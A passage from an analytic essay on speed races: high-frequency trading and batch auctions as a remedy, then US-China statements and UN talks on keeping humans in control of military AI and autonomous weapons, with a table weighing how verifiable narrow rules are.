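Ordinary market data do not show these races because they omit failed attempts to trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained every message, including failed attempts, that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies' shares during nine weeks in autumn 2015. For the 100 largest companies, they found an average of about one race per minute in each company's shares. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about a fifth of trading, and six firms won more than 80 per cent of them.

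The average race was worth only about £2, but races across all the world's stock markets are estimated to total about $5 billion a year. That estimate is extrapolated from one exchange in 2015, so it is a rough guide to the size of the problem today.

Buying better equipment does not protect a dealer. If ten firms are equally fast, one is the dealer trying to cancel and nine are trying to snipe, so the dealer's message arrives first only one time in ten. The dealer recovers its losses by charging investors more. Suppose a share's value jumps by 5 cents once a minute and four investors trade the share every minute. If the dealer charges each investor 1 cent, it takes in 4 cents a minute, and snipers can gain 4 cents from each jump (5 cents minus the dealer's 1 cent charge). If the dealer charged less, it would earn more by sniping other dealers than by posting prices. So investors pay 4 cents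 a minute, the same amount that the fast firms compete for and spend on cables.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim) found that years of competition had not made these opportunities smaller or rarer. It had only raised the speed a firm needed to exploit them, so firms kept paying for an advantage their rivals soon matched, as in the two-rival game.

### Making traders compete on price

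Cramton and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all in one auction at a single price. Orders that arrive early in the interval have no advantage over later ones.

This helps in two ways. First, most news now reaches everybody before the next auction closes. A firm that is 3 milliseconds faster than its rivals benefits from its lead only if the news arrives in the last 3 per cent of the interval between auctions. For a lead of 10 microseconds, that window is the last 0.01 per cent.

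In an auction, fast firms must also compete on price. Suppose a slow dealer is still offering a share at $100 when the fast firms know it is worth $100.05. Under the usual rules, the first firm to respond buys it for $100 and keeps the 5 cents. In an auction, several fast firms bid for the share, and each is willing to pay almost $100.05. The dealer gets nearly the full value, so the firms have little to gain from racing. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 per cent.

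In the two-rival game, the auction moves *p* close to one half. The auction has a great advantage over an agreement that depends on catching cheats, because the exchange doesn't need to know whether a person or a program sent an order, or to punish anyone for being fast.

But auctions every tenth of a second would not bring people back into trading, since nobody can deliberate that quickly. Daily auctions might, but investors would have to wait up to a day to trade. Budish lists the advantages and drawbacks of a much longer interval as an open research question. Removing the reward for being a microsecond faster is therefore easier than giving people time to deliberate, which requires everyone to accept a much longer delay.

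### Why exchanges kept the old rules

Exchanges and regulators have made only modest changes. Several exchanges proposed a "speed bump", a tiny delay meant to give dealers time to withdraw old prices. Aquilina and colleagues list proposals from the Investors' Exchange (IEX) in 2015, the Chicago Stock Exchange in 2016, and Cboe EDGA, ICE Futures and the London Metal Exchange in 2019. The US Securities and Exchange Commission approved IEX as an exchange in 2016 with a delay of 350 millionths of a second. In 2020 it rejected Cboe EDGA's plan, which would have delayed only the orders that trade against posted prices. Regulators have no broad consensus on what to do. Budish said in May 2023 that private innovation could solve the problem but had not yet done so.

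Exchanges earn little from trades because competition keeps their fees at about a hundredth of a cent per share on each side. American exchanges earn more than $1 billion a year from selling speed advantages, such as faster data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. An auction that made speed worthless would eliminate this income.

In a model that Budish developed with Robin Lee and John Shim, a new exchange that offered auctions would take everyone's customers at first. But other exchanges could easily copy the design, and once several had, competition would drive all their profits to zero. If the existing exchanges foresee this, they can all do better by keeping the old rules. They too are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and their successful cooperation preserves the race for speed.

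Investors have little reason to object to the races, which cost them about 42 pence on average on a £10,000 trade. The few fast firms that share billions from the races have a strong reason to lobby to keep them. Budish thinks regulators could certainly end the races by ordering exchanges to hold auctions, and that a smaller intervention might be enough if it persuaded one exchange to switch first.

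The case gives some support to premise 5, even though a solution exists and requires no verification. Companies that sell faster tools or services may also resist changes to other contests. For example, a company that advertises the speed of its targeting software would lose business under a treaty that made speed useless.

### Contests without an exchange

An exchange can process orders at fixed intervals because every order passes through it. In war, no authority can hold back both sides' attacks until an interval ends, and an army that waited could be destroyed before then.

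States can sometimes use distance to gain time for decisions. Missiles based farther away take longer to arrive, so leaders on the other side have more minutes to find out what is happening and decide how to respond. Two rivals could agree to keep certain weapons out of range of each other's capitals, and satellites could check whether they had. The sea similarly gave Japan's leaders more time until steamships arrived. Distance would help less against cyberattacks, or in wars that have already begun.

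The analogy works better for firms, because governments can control when they launch products. If a regulator required every social network to wait 30 days between filing a risk review and launching a feature, a company with automated reviews would launch no sooner than one whose staff spent three weeks on them. The regulator could also apply the rule to foreign companies that want to offer the feature in that country. The waiting period would remove the competitive reason to dismiss human reviewers, but a company would still save their wages, and Cigna showed that saving money can be reason enough.

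### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had not made this statement before. Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point.

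The statement has no inspectors but may not need them. If both countries can retaliate after any attack, deciding to launch a few minutes sooner gains very little, so *p* is close to one half. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people on both sides, so neither country has much reason to cheat. A country would be tempted again if it feared losing its weapons or its leaders in a surprise attack, because it might then want a system that could fire before anyone had time to decide.

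That also makes the statement weak evidence against premise 5, since it forbids something neither side had much reason to do. The statement still allows AI to interpret the warning signals and recommend a response. A president who has six minutes to decide and sees a screen reporting incoming missiles with 99 per cent confidence would formally control the decision but might have little freedom to reject the AI's advice.

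In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November. The channel could help if, for instance, a drone fired by mistake and one side needed to explain before the other responded. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes Trump telling reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

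Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI.

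VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. In the Chinese account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but did not mention military decisions. The Chinese summary also recorded a pledge to cooperate more on AI. The United States had not yet published a summary when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. The 2024 nuclear statement is firmer because both governments put it in writing.

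Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The first version would cover every target in a campaign. The second would allow a president to approve a war and then let software choose all 13,000 targets. That version would require almost nothing of either country, since no government is likely to want a machine to start its wars.

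TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, which operations count as major, or how much human participation is enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He added that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries.

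Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with the two countries' competition over AI. That is believable for the decision to start a war, which leaders usually consider for days or weeks, but it would not be true of decisions during a war, when involving a person takes time that an enemy could use.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 member countries can block a proposal. A few countries object repeatedly. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States, all of which are investing in these weapons.

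A group of government experts had made real progress before the decisive meeting. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

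The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, discusses the draft of that report in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft required human judgement and control, testing in realistic conditions, and systems whose behaviour people can predict, trace and explain. It prohibited weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

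The ICRC also wanted rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stop being one when they get off, so a weapon that selected it in the morning might hit schoolchildren in the afternoon. A tank's status is much less likely to change. These rules would leave fewer value judgments to the machine because people would have decided in advance what it may attack and excluded many cases that require fresh thought.

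Before the conference, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. At the conference, the United States offered five years of talks on optional guidelines, and Russia delayed the start by objecting to the agenda, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). On 21 November 2026, delegates agreed on a compromise that gives experts two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

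The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, because the month before, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations. Those states could write a treaty without the countries that object. It would restrain its members and might make autonomous weapons less respectable, but it would not bind the powers whose rivalry creates most of the pressure.

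The talks are also slow, and by 2028 they will have lasted 14 years. "Diplomats are very slow," the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told KPBS that autonomous weapons are likely to spread in the meantime, because individuals, criminals and armed groups can buy or build some of them. A treaty between governments would not bind those groups, but governments could respond to them without delegating as much to AI as they would against an equal opponent.

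Even a strong treaty might not affect most delegation to AI. Like the Pentagon's directive, it would probably not cover systems such as Maven, so an army could comply by having an officer approve each recommended target with a single click.

### Narrow rules and a general one

A rule that people must make every value judgment in war would be very hard to enforce. Breaking it could bring a large advantage, there are too many decisions to inspect, and people don't agree on exactly which judgments are about values and which are about facts. Narrower rules differ in how much one side would gain by cheating and how much of the cheating its rival could see.

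| Rule | Gain from cheating | What a rival could observe |
|---|---|---|
| People decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Small while both sides can retaliate | Very little before a launch |
| A person approves each major operation | Very small | That someone gave an order |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Possibly large in a close war | Captured weapons and patterns of attack |
| People make every value judgment in a war | Large when speed decides battles | Signatures, staff numbers and reaction times |

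The table shows why governments agree most easily to rules that change little. The first two rules would not slow them down much, so they can accept them even with weak verification. The ban on targeting people is a better test of premise 5, because an army might gain from breaking it and its enemy could sometimes prove the violation. A captured drone may contain software for recognising human figures. However, the army could claim that an operator had always been in control, or install the software by an update just before an attack.

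Some people reject weighing gains against harms here at all. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told KPBS that letting an algorithm decide who lives or dies crosses a moral line, however good the technology gets. A government that agreed would refuse to delegate even if it expected to lose by refusing. Most military powers have not taken that position, so an agreement that includes them probably has to appeal to governments that do weigh gains against harms.

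Negotiators could look for other decisions in which a mistake would hurt both sides and a short wait would do little harm. One possible example is killing a commander who is taking part in ceasefire talks. An agreement could require a named political leader on each side to approve any such strike. The rule would cover few cases, and both sides would benefit from keeping the talks alive. The other side would notice a violation as soon as its negotiator was killed, but it could not tell whether the leader had thought about the order before signing it.
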